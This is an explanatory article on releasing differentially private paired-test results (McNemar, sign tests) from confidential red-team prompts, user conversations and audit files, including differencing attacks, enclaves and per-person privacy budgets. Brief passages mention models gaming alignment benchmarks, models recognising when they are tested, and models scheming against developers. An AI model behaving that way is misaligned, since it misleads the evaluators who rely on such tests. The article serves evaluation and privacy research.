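# Publishing Statistically Significant Model Comparisons from Confidential Evaluation Data with Differentially Private Paired Tests

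## What does it mean to compare two models on confidential data?

Evaluating an AI model means running it on a set of prompts and scoring its answers. Developers evaluate their own models, and outside groups check the developers' work. Before a new version replaces an old one, the evaluator can run both on the same prompts and report the difference, for instance that the new version gives dangerous advice less often. Some differences are due to chance, so a careful evaluator adds a statistical test. When the prompts are confidential, as many are, the evaluator publishes the result without them.

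The result still depends on the prompts, so a reader who already knows most of the data can sometimes use a published rate or p-value to infer the part the evaluator meant to keep secret. Sealed hardware (a secure enclave) hides data while a computer works on it, but doesn't limit what the published number reveals. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits what a published number can reveal about any one entry in a dataset. The usual way to achieve it is to add random noise of a known size. Statisticians have since built noisy versions of many standard tests, mostly for medical and social data. Some of these tests are for paired measurements, such as a patient's blood pressure before and after a treatment, or two models' scores on one prompt.

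### Three kinds of confidential data

Red-team prompts are attempts by a group of people, the red team, to make a model misbehave. Publishing a prompt that still works on a deployed model hurts the public, because anyone can copy it. Publication also hurts the evaluator, because developers can train on the prompts, on purpose or by accident, and a good score then means very little. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds it hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Cotra still argues mainly for publication, because safety standards cannot develop on opaque judgment. A developer with a safer version to announce and an evaluator who wants others to rely on the finding both have reason to publish.

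When the data are user conversations, it is easier to see who is at risk. A user may have described an illness, pasted in an employer's contract, or written about relatives who never used the product. Revealing only that someone's conversation is in the data can also harm them. If the evaluator drew the set from conversations that a filter had flagged for self-harm, anyone who learns that a person's conversation is in the set also learns that it was flagged.

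Developers have good reason to use such data anyway. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, replays earlier conversations using a candidate model to estimate how that model will behave after launch (AI Brief, *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting*, 2026). OpenAI reported that the method improved risk estimates and made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested. It also suits paired comparison, since two models can answer the same conversation. The developer would like to publish the result, which supports a decision to launch the model or hold it back. AI Brief describes the replayed conversations as privacy-preserving, but publishing a comparison computed from them releases further information about them, whatever OpenAI did to the conversations beforehand.

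Audit files are the records that an outside evaluator reads inside a company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an example. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will see selected internal alignment evaluations, safety documentation and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. Disclosure can hurt the company because the transcripts reveal its methods. It can also hurt employees and customers if records of internal or commercial use contain their instructions and code. Here the auditor is most eager to publish. The company has mixed interests, since a good report adds to its credibility but any report reduces its secrecy somewhat.

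### What outside evaluators may publish

Until recently, evaluators needed the developer's permission to publish. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Similarly, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions.

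In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It said it cannot publish everything itself because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within a category.

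The first hard case under those rules came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings relied on it.

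OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models scheme against their developers) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). The terms differ by assessor. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report before release and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

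Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had complained by 4 December that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo will be unable to settle the questions it came to study.

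Differential privacy helps an evaluator when the objection to a number is that it might expose a prompt, a conversation or a person, because the evaluator can answer with a calculated bound. It does not help when the company objects to the finding itself. Anthropic described its redactions to METR as aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers, and noise that protects single records does not hide a fact about the whole company. Likewise, no amount of noise would let Transluce publish a comparison between a released model and an internal-only successor. Even where the bound is relevant, the evaluator can only use it to argue for publication, since at Anthropic the company still decides what counts as sensitive.

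### The running example and the ordinary test

Suppose that an evaluator holds 2,000 private red-team prompts and runs an old and a new version of a model on each. A grader marks every answer as a pass or a failure, where a failure is a harmful answer. These invented counts serve as the example from here to the end:

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 1,680 | 80 | 1,760 |
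| Old model fails | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Total | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |

The old model fails on 240 prompts, or 12%, and the new one on 200, or 10%. Is the new model better, or did it do better on these prompts by chance?

That question only makes sense if the prompts represent a larger set of prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions that the evaluator might have used. The 2,000 prompts are a sample from that population, and the aim is to learn about performance on all of it. A large gap in a small sample may be weak evidence of a real difference. In one of Miller's invented comparisons, a gap of 3.1 percentage points on 164 coding questions is compatible with chance, while a gap of 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions is not.

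The natural tool is a paired test, a test on the differences between two models' scores on the same prompts. For pass/fail scores, the classic paired test is McNemar's test, published in 1947. It excludes the 1,680 prompts that both models pass and the 120 that both fail, because these count equally for the two models. The remaining 200 prompts are discordant, meaning that exactly one model fails, so the discordance rate is 10%.

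The null hypothesis is the assumption that the test tries to knock down. Here it is that the two models have the same failure rate on the population of prompts. If that is true, each discordant prompt is like the toss of a fair coin: half the time the old model is the one that fails, half the time the new one. Two hundred tosses should give about 100 heads, with a standard deviation of √200/2, or about 7.1. The evaluator has 120. In general, with b prompts on which the old model alone fails and c on which the new model alone fails, McNemar's statistic is

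z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = (120 − 80)/√200 = 40/14.14 ≈ 2.83.

So the split lies 2.83 standard deviations from an even one. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a split at least this lopsided in either direction. For z = 2.83 it is about 0.005. (It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, although people often read it that way.)

The sign test gives nearly the same result as McNemar's test without relying on a normal approximation. It counts the prompts on which each model scores higher, drops the ties, and compares the split with the exact binomial distribution for fair coin tosses. For a split of 120 to 80, the two-sided p-value is about 0.006. On pass/fail data, the sign test is the exact form of McNemar's test. Unlike McNemar's test, it also works on graded scores, such as marks out of ten, where it uses only the direction of each difference and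 ignores its size.

An evaluator who wants a yes-or-no answer must fix a cut-off beforehand, usually a p-value of 0.05, which corresponds to a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 200 discordant prompts, a split of 114 to 86 just passes. If the models are equally good, the evaluator will still announce a difference about one time in twenty. The cut-off sets the rate of these false alarms, which are called type I errors.

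A test can also miss a real difference. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a stated size. Suppose that over the whole population, as in the sample, the old model alone fails on 6% of prompts and the new model alone on 4%. Across fresh draws of 2,000 prompts, z would vary around 2.83 with a standard deviation of about 1, and it would exceed 1.96 about 81% of the time. With 500 prompts, z would vary around 1.41 and power would fall to about 29%, so an evaluator would usually miss the real improvement. Adding noise for privacy lowers power further, and making up for that loss is largely a matter of using more prompts.

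Many readers want the size of the improvement as well as the verdict. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each question and computing the standard error of the average difference, which is the square root of the variance of the differences divided by the number of questions. In the running example, each difference is +1, −1 or 0, the average is 0.02, and the standard error is about 0.0071. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, from 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Miller calls this pairing a "free" reduction in variance, and it narrows the interval whenever the two models tend to score low on the same questions.

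Two things can distort this calculation even without privacy. First, the test assumes independent prompts, but red-teamers tend to write many variations on one trick. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions on each passage, the standard error was 1.34 points when it accounted for the grouping and 0.44 when it did not. Correcting an error of that proportion in the running example would cut z from 2.83 to below 1. Second, models answer with some randomness. If both versions fail a prompt half the time, that prompt will be discordant in half of all runs, although the models do not differ on it. This does not bias the test, since chance favors each model equally often, but it adds discordant prompts that carry no information. Running each prompt several times and averaging the scores reduces the problem.

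### Differential privacy, with one noisy count

Suppose the evaluator publishes only one number from the table, the new model's 200 failures. An adversary who has obtained 1,999 of the 2,000 prompts runs the new model on them and counts 199 failures. From the published total, the adversary can infer that the new model fails on the last prompt. The example deliberately assumes an unrealistically well-informed adversary, because a guarantee that holds against such a person also holds against anyone who knows less.

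Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces the output, not of the output. Two datasets are neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one record, which someone has replaced with another. The record is a single prompt for now, although it could also be a conversation or everything that one person contributed. Let M be a procedure, random noise included, that turns a dataset into something publishable. M satisfies differential privacy with privacy budget ε (epsilon) if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

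Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In the strict form, δ (delta) is zero. Some procedures need a tiny positive δ, which allows a small probability that the bound fails.

A small ε means that the output would have been almost as likely with any other record in that place. The factor e^ε is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5, which is a rather weak guarantee. The factor also limits how much an adversary's beliefs can change. An adversary who starts with even odds that the last prompt is a failure can become at most 73% sure when ε = 1, and 52.5% sure when ε = 0.1. Publishing the exact count violates the definition for every ε, because the output 200 has probability one under the true data and probability zero under a neighbouring dataset with 199 failures.

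Because neighbours have the same size, the size is not protected. The evaluator can announce that there were 2,000 prompts, and divide by 2,000, without using any of the privacy budget. Many works on differential privacy instead define neighbours as datasets that differ by the addition or removal of one record, which makes the size private. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so a guarantee of ε under that convention is a guarantee of 2ε under this one. Anyone comparing budgets across papers needs to check which convention each uses.

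The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity of the statistic, which is the most it can change when one record is replaced. Replacing one prompt can change the number of failures by at most 1, so that count has a sensitivity of 1. The difference b − c, which is 40 in the example, has a sensitivity of 2, because replacing a prompt on which only the old model fails with one on which only the new model fails lowers the difference to 38. An average of unbounded scores has no finite sensitivity, since one extreme score could change it by any amount, so evaluators must fix the range of the scores beforehand.

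The Laplace mechanism adds random noise to the statistic. The noise is drawn from the Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves back to back, with its peak at zero. Its density at x is (1/2s) × e^(−|x|/s), where the scale s equals the sensitivity divided by ε. This gives ε-differential privacy because replacing one record shifts the centre of the output's distribution by at most the sensitivity, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity/s), or e^ε.

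With a sensitivity of 1 and ε = 1, the noise scale is 1. If the computer draws +1.3, the evaluator publishes 201.3. Suppose an adversary already knows of 199 failures. If the last prompt is also a failure, the true count is 200 and the density at 201.3 is about 0.136. If it is not, the true count is 199 and the density is about 0.050. The ratio of these densities is e^1, or about 2.72, which is the maximum that ε = 1 allows. The adversary learns something about the last prompt, but much less than the exact count would have revealed.

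An honest reader loses little accuracy at ε = 1. Laplace noise stays within three times its scale 95% of the time, so the published count is usually within 3 of the true count, or 0.15 percentage points on 2,000 prompts. Random sampling of prompts already gives the failure rate a standard error of 0.67 points. At ε = 0.1, the scale is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 failures, roughly equal to the sampling error of about 13. An error of 1.5 percentage points would then not be unusual, which is large compared with the example's total improvement of 2 points.

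Once the evaluator has published 201.3, anyone can round it to 201, divide it by 2,000 to get 10.07%, or combine it with other facts they know, and the privacy guarantee still holds. This rule is called post-processing, and it means that computing on an already private output causes no further privacy loss, as long as the computation doesn't use the original data again. If the evaluator goes back to the table and releases a noisy count for the old model as well, again at ε = 1, the two privacy losses add up to a budget of 2 under a rule called composition.

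A valid private test has to include the privacy noise in its null distribution. Suppose an evaluator adds noise to the counts, puts the noisy counts into McNemar's formula, and publishes the z. The privacy guarantee would still hold, because post-processing preserves it. But the cut-off of 1.96 accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, so with the added noise the evaluator would get false positives more than one time in twenty.

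Statisticians who work on differential privacy have studied that problem for years, but people who evaluate AI models have rarely encountered it. Miller's five recommendations cover standard errors, grouped questions, variance reduction, pairing and power; none deals with keeping the questions secret. The two literatures have developed separately, and no known published study combines them. The private tests are published, along with their proofs and simulations. Their application to the 2,000 prompts above is a new derivation, and no one has yet checked it on a real red-team set.

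## What can a published significance result reveal?

An adversary who holds 1,999 of the 2,000 prompts is an extreme case. If the evaluator publishes an exact p-value, removes one person's conversation and publishes the recomputed p-value, a reader who has seen none of the prompts can also work out how the two models did on that conversation.

### A differencing attack

Suppose the 2,000 prompts in the running example are conversations, each from a different user. The evaluator publishes the sample size, the direction of the result (the new model did better) and McNemar's p-value to six decimals, 0.004678. One user then withdraws, so the evaluator drops that conversation, recalculates on the remaining 1,999 and publishes the new p-value. Someone could compare the two releases to try to isolate what that user contributed, which is called a differencing attack.

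McNemar's formula uses only the discordant counts, so the update can take just three values:

| On the withdrawn conversation | Discordant counts afterwards | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models passed, or both failed | 120 and 80 | 2.828 | 0.00468 |
| Only the old model failed | 119 and 80 | 2.765 | 0.00570 |
| Only the new model failed | 120 and 79 | 2.906 | 0.00366 |

If the p-value rises after a conversation is removed, only the old model failed on that conversation, and if it falls, only the new model did. A reader can infer this without knowing the counts, because removing a conversation on which only the old model failed always weakens the evidence for the new model.

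A reader can still recover the counts. The first p-value converts to z² = 8, and with 2,000 prompts only 30 pairs of discordant counts give that value, from 8 and 0 up to 1,023 and 899. The p-value after the update, 0.00570, fits only one of these pairs, 120 and 80. The nearest alternatives (99 and 63, or 143 and 99) would have given 0.00581 and 0.00561.

Most evaluators would also publish the failure rates, which makes the results even easier to infer. Rates of 12% and 10% mean that b − c is 40, so there are 40²/8 = 200 discordant prompts, and a reader can work out both counts from the first release alone. Exact rates also distinguish two outcomes that the p-value does not. Both failure counts drop by one if both models failed on the withdrawn conversation, and stay the same if both passed.

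The old model may well be the one the user talked to. If the grader was checking for dangerous advice about self-harm, the reader has learned that the old model gave some in response to this user's conversation.

To expose someone who withdrew, a reader must know who it was, that nobody else withdrew, and which test the evaluator used. The evaluator must also have kept the original answers, since rerunning the models would change the counts by more than one record. A relative or an employer might know that someone had asked for a deletion, but a stranger usually wouldn't. Subtraction can also work when nobody withdraws. If an evaluator publishes results for all users and for all users outside one small firm, the two results expose the firm in the same way. The counts above are invented, and no known publication documents such an attack on a real model comparison.

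In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on genetic studies. They showed that someone who already has a person's genome can tell from a study's aggregate statistics whether that person took part. The US National Institutes of Health then removed all such data from public websites, according to *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018). The attacker is in effect running a significance test of whether the published averages look more like those of a sample with this person in it or without. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) traces this connection to early work on the genetic case. But genetic studies publish statistics on many positions in the genome, and each adds a little evidence. A single p-value gives an attacker with only general knowledge much less evidence.

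An attacker who knows more can succeed with fewer published numbers. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) attacked exact counts computed from US census data, with fewer published counts than people. Their attacker knew the target's other characteristics, knew that nobody else in the data shared them, and had a similar dataset for comparison. The attack caught 14% of the cases it was looking for, with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

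### Verdicts, rounding, redaction and group sizes

An evaluator might leave out the p-value and publish only the verdict, "significantly better". This would work quite well in the running example, where the result would stay significant until fourteen users had withdrawn on whose conversations only the old model failed. But with a split of 114 to 86, one such withdrawal is enough. The z falls from 1.98 to 1.91, the verdict changes, and the reader learns exactly what the p-value would have revealed. The evaluator also can't reassure readers that the result is far from the cut-off, because that would reveal another fact about the data.

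Even in a large dataset, a verdict can depend on a few records. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, put a different model in first place. Private tests address this by making the verdict slightly random.

Rounding creates the same problem at many more cut-offs. To three decimals, the p-values in the table become 0.005, 0.006 and 0.004, which still gives everything away. To two decimals they are 0.00, 0.01 and 0.00, so a reader can still recognise a user on whose conversation only the old model failed. Writing "p < 0.01" hides all three, but another dataset's p-value could start just below 0.01 and cross it after one withdrawal. Coarser rounding makes crossings rarer without putting any limit on what a crossing reveals.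 (Random noise added to the p-value is a different matter, because it leaves no fixed edge to cross.)

Redaction matters when the evaluator illustrates a finding with examples or summaries, which can contain names, addresses and similar strings. A p-value contains none. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often such summaries leak. Mehta planted "canaries", such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in 3,000 synthetic conversations, clustered the conversations by topic, and published a summary of each cluster that quoted typical examples. Canaries appeared word for word in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. After Mehta withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and used software to blank out identifying strings, leaks fell to zero and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

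That zero is weaker evidence of privacy than it appears. The redaction software searched for the same kinds of strings that Mehta had planted, and the test counted only verbatim copies, so it would have missed a description such as "the developer from Palo Alto". Mehta also applied the two defences together, so we can't tell from the result which one prevented the leaks. For especially sensitive topics, Mehta suggests publishing only aggregate statistics, because counts and averages cannot repeat a user's words. However, the differencing attack shows that they can still reveal a user's outcomes.

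Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, combines redaction with minimum group sizes. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how a language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters and drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A model describes each remaining cluster, again without private details, and a last check removes descriptions that still contain some. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no clusters with private data. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum sizes and the last check, and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy because it is difficult to apply to rich text, but that reason doesn't apply to a p-value, which is one number.

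Outside researchers already use this system to compare models on private data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a METR study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from before and after a new model's release. METR saw only categories and percentages. Its preliminary finding is that newer models save users significantly more time.

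Minimum sizes don't stop the differencing attack, since 2,000 and 1,999 are both above any reasonable minimum. Minimum sizes can also fail within a single release. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations where 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system suppresses the last category because it is too small, but readers can infer that the one remaining conversation was "high". Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm unless it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person or group. The guarantee of differential privacy has no such exception, because it doesn't depend on guessing which disclosures will matter.

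Anthropic guards against subtraction across studies by drawing a fresh random sample for each study from its own time window. The company would reconsider this approach if it ran several studies on one sample. This defence is sensible for a company with millions of conversations, but an evaluator with one fixed set of 2,000 red-team prompts cannot draw a fresh sample for each study.

Researchers also disagree about how well Clio's layers withstand a determined attacker. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks with the clusters it planned to publish, and they could not reidentify anyone. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) assumed a stronger attacker, who plants conversations in the data before the analysis. Using a local copy of Clio and synthetic medical conversations, they recovered private medical details from many of the conversations,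 and the model that checks for leaks did not detect the problem. The attack succeeded much less often as the dataset grew. Anthropic considers planting possible but far too difficult for the reward, partly because outsiders don't know a study's question or sampling window in advance. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers on a study, or people close to them, might know enough. Neither side can quantify the remaining risk, which is the basic problem with defences of this kind.

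### What a formal guarantee costs

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a simplified version of Clio with differential privacy throughout. A private algorithm finds the cluster centres, and the system adds noise to each cluster's size before deciding whether to publish it. For each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the summary using only the keywords with the highest noisy counts. This last step doesn't use the conversations, so it is post-processing. The privacy budgets for the other steps add up by composition, and the guarantee holds however the language models behave.

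The loss of quality was severe. Liu and colleagues found that about 72% of the topics in the non-private summaries survived with a privacy budget of 10 for clustering and 5 for keywords. With budgets of 2 and 1, only 8% survived, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the larger budgets give weak privacy, since a total of 15 allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of more than three million. In one case, a conversation in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian ended up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology" in the private summary.

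Two attacks tested whether Urania's privacy guarantee protects users in practice. Liu and colleagues built a detector for one sensitive conversation among 100. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private system. That gap is small and the attack is weak, so the attack by Annamalai and colleagues is more informative. It was much less reliable against Urania than against Clio, even at a privacy budget of 25. However, Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, so a user who contributed fifty gets far less protection than the stated budget suggests.

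Differential privacy should reduce the accuracy of a significance test much less than it reduces Urania's. Urania has to find thousands of topics, many of them small, and noise affects small groups most. A comparison of two models needs only one or two noisy counts over the whole dataset, which lose little accuracy at ε = 1.

### Secure enclaves protect the inputs

Everything so far concerns output privacy, meaning what a published result reveals. Input privacy is about who can see the prompts and the model while the test runs. An evaluator who sends prompts to a developer's servers lets the developer see them, and a developer who hands over a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) risks losing its most valuable property.

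A secure enclave lets both sides keep their secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature against the manufacturer's certificates.
2. One party starts an enclave on a cloud computer. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company can't read it.
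3. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of each layer of software in the enclave and signs the list. Both parties compare the fingerprints with those of software they trust. This check is called attestation.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the prompts, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. A party can black out secret passages if a program confirms that they call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
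5. The enclave runs the code, releases the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

Both parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer not to collude with the cloud company.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this procedure, first tried it in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that nothing in the trial was secret. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Setting up and approving the computation took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds to move the files and run the test. So the trial mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. Beers and Toner (2025) point out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing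 Technologies* that Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, though not its data.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot involving real secrets, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it mainly as protection against contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions beforehand. AVERI, an independent research institute, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts for eliciting harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and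 Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

*Double Blind Evals*, the technical account of the same pilot, reports no scores but acknowledges gaps in the pilot's protections. Removing all of Google's proprietary code from the software that runs Gemini would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust Google for part of the proof that Google wasn't viewing the confidential data.

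None of these projects limits what a released score discloses. In the 2024 trial, researchers attached an "output policy" to their code, and in the Google pilot the parties could choose who received the result, but the accounts describe no added noise and no bound on what recipients could infer. OpenMined's toolkit draws on differential privacy, according to Beers and Toner, but no account of either test mentions applying it to the result. Computing an exact p-value in an enclave instead of on a laptop doesn't change the number, so the differencing attack works equally well.

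Engineers can combine the two kinds of protection. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system that runs language models on user data inside enclaves and releases only differentially private totals. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) proposes running models in enclaves and controlling what their outputs leak. Both systems use models to analyse data rather than testing whether one model is better than another. In the running example, a similar design would hide the 2,000 prompts from the developer during the test, then release noisy discordant counts with an attestation that the enclave had added the noise.

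## Whose data counts as one record?

Adding noise to the discordant counts protects one record at a time, and the evaluator decides what counts as one record. That choice determines whom the guarantee protects and how much noise the evaluator must add.

### From one prompt to a whole organisation

Suppose 100 red-teamers at five contractors wrote the 2,000 prompts in the running example. Each person wrote 20, in conversations of up to five prompts. The difference in failures, b − c, is 40, and replacing one prompt can change it by 2.

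Now suppose one person wrote k prompts. If only the old model fails on all of them, they add k to the difference. If only the new model fails on all of them, they subtract k. Replacing everything that person wrote can therefore change the difference by 2k. The same reasoning applies to conversations and contractors:

| Record | Most prompts in one record | Sensitivity of b − c, and noise scale at ε = 1 |
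|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 | 2 |
| Conversation | 5 | 10 |
| Red-teamer | 20 | 40 |
| Contractor | 400 | 800 |

The random choice of prompts already gives the difference a standard deviation of about 14. Noise with a scale of 2 adds little variation, and noise with a scale of 10 adds about as much as the choice of prompts does. A scale of 40 equals the improvement itself, and a scale of 800 makes the published number useless.

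Treating each prompt as one record is sensible when the secret is the wording of each attack and the writers are paid staff with nothing personal in the data. It is a poor choice for user data. If only the old model gave harmful advice in each of one user's 20 conversations, those conversations move the difference by 20, which noise with a scale of 2 cannot hide. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide to private synthetic data, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that protecting single examples has limited meaning in most real applications. They prefer to protect a person's entire contribution, or a larger unit such as an organisation. A hospital may want protection for all its patients as a group, but few datasets contain enough hospitals to make that practical.

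Group privacy converts a per-prompt guarantee into a per-red-teamer guarantee. Replacing one prompt multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, so replacing all 20 of a red-teamer's prompts multiplies it by at most e^(20ε). A budget of 1 per prompt is a budget of 20 per red-teamer, which allows the probability to grow by a factor of about 485 million. To give each red-teamer a budget of 1, the evaluator can run the prompt-level method with ε = 0.05. The noise scale is then 2/0.05 = 40, as in the table.

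One release can therefore have several privacy guarantees, depending on what counts as a record. With a noise scale of 40, the privacy budget ε is 0.05 for a prompt, 0.25 for a conversation, 1 for a red-teamer and 20 for a contractor. An evaluator who publishes "ε = 1" without saying what counts as a record omits the more important part of the guarantee.

Evaluators rarely know exactly which records belong to which person, because they have account names, and some people use two accounts while some households share one. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the guarantee weakens gradually in such cases, so someone with two accounts has a privacy budget of 2 where the evaluator promised 1.

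### Capping or averaging

Red-teamers usually write different numbers of prompts. Suppose instead that ten people wrote 110 prompts each and the other ninety wrote 10 each. The total is still 2,000, but the sensitivity of the difference is now 220, because the noise has to hide the contribution of even the most prolific person.

A contribution cap reduces the sensitivity. The evaluator picks a cap k, draws at most k prompts at random from each person, and discards the rest. With a cap of 10, sensitivity falls to 20 and 1,000 prompts remain. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), a paper on measuring online advertising, explains that a low cap discards many records and biases the result, while a high cap requires more noise. Its method sets the cap from a noisy quantile of the number of records per person, which uses some of the privacy budget.

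The bias can be large enough to reverse the result. Suppose the new model improved on the elaborate attacks that the prolific people favour, and became slightly worse on everyone else's:

| Authors | Prompts | Only the old model fails | Only the new model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten prolific people | 1,100 | 85 | 35 |
| Ninety others | 900 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 2,000 | 120 | 80 |

Over all 2,000 prompts, the new model's failure rate is 2 percentage points lower. With a cap of 50 prompts per person, the expected improvement is 0.9 points. With a cap of 10, the new model's failure rate is 0.5 points higher, because the prolific people supply a tenth of the prompts instead of more than half.

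The evaluator can also keep every prompt and average the differences for each person. If a person wrote 20 prompts, and the old model alone failed on two of them while the new model alone failed on one, that person's average is (2 − 1)/20 = 0.05. Each average lies between −1 and 1 however many prompts the person wrote, so replacing one person changes the mean over n people by at most 2/n. With 100 people that is 2 percentage points, the same as with a cap of 10 prompts per person (20/1,000). Averaging is better here because it discards no prompts and so measures people who wrote many prompts more precisely.

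Like the low cap, averaging changes the question, and in this example it also puts the new model 0.5 points behind. It estimates how the models compare for a typical person, while the original count estimates how they compare on a typical prompt. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) takes the second approach, dividing the sum of all records by the number of records, so people with more records count for more. An evaluator needs the average over prompts to estimate how many harmful answers a model will produce after launch, but the average over people to estimate how the typical user will fare. The evaluator must choose between them before seeing the scores, so that it can't pick the one with the better result.

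The number of prompts each person wrote may be sensitive, for instance if a filter selected conversations about self-harm. *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* (2023) distinguishes guarantees that treat this number as public from guarantees that protect it. With a cap of k, the sensitivity of b − c is 2k in both cases. But if each person's number is private, so is the total number of prompts, and the evaluator can no longer divide by that total without using some of the privacy budget. An average over people avoids this problem because it divides only by the number of people.

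With 100 people, a sensitivity of 2 points still means noise as large as the improvement, so person-level privacy works best with far more people. One way to reduce the noise is to scale it to how closely the averages cluster instead of to their full possible range, as the estimators in *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021) do. In the equal case, with 20 independent prompts per person, the averages would have a standard deviation of only about 0.07. The evaluator could limit each average to between −0.25 and 0.25, which would alter very few of them and cut the sensitivity from 2 points to 0.5.

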